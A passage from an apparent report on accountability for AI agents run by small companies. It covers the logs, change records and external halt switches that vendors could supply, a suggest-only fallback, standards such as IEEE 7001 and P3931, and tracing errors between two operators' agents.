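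| Loop vendor | A list of changes, a timed log it can export, and a halt that works outside the model | Record actions in its own tools and keep control of the passwords |
| Email and hosting firms | Timed records of their own, and notice of changes to their services | Send all requests through its own software, which records them |

One fallback is to let the agent only suggest fixes and have an engineer deploy them. The company then needs much less evidence about the model. It loses some of the benefit of having an agent, but that is a reasonable trade-off when it can't inspect the model.

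A small company has little power to demand better terms from a model developer. Staufer and colleagues found that almost all the agents in the Index relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so a customer who dislikes one developer's terms has few alternatives. A version of IEEE 7001 for agents could help by specifying a standard set of evidence for model developers to supply. A developer could prepare this evidence once for thousands of customers, who could easily notice if an item were missing.

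Making the operator responsible works less well when there are two operators. A clinic might use its own agent to write bug reports, which the release agent would then act on. Each operator could assess its own agent thoroughly without examining how a mistake passes from one agent to the other. Registries of agent descriptions, which IEEE P3931 is meant to specify, might help each operator learn about the other's agent. The operators could also agree to put a shared reference number on every message, so that an investigator could match the two logs.
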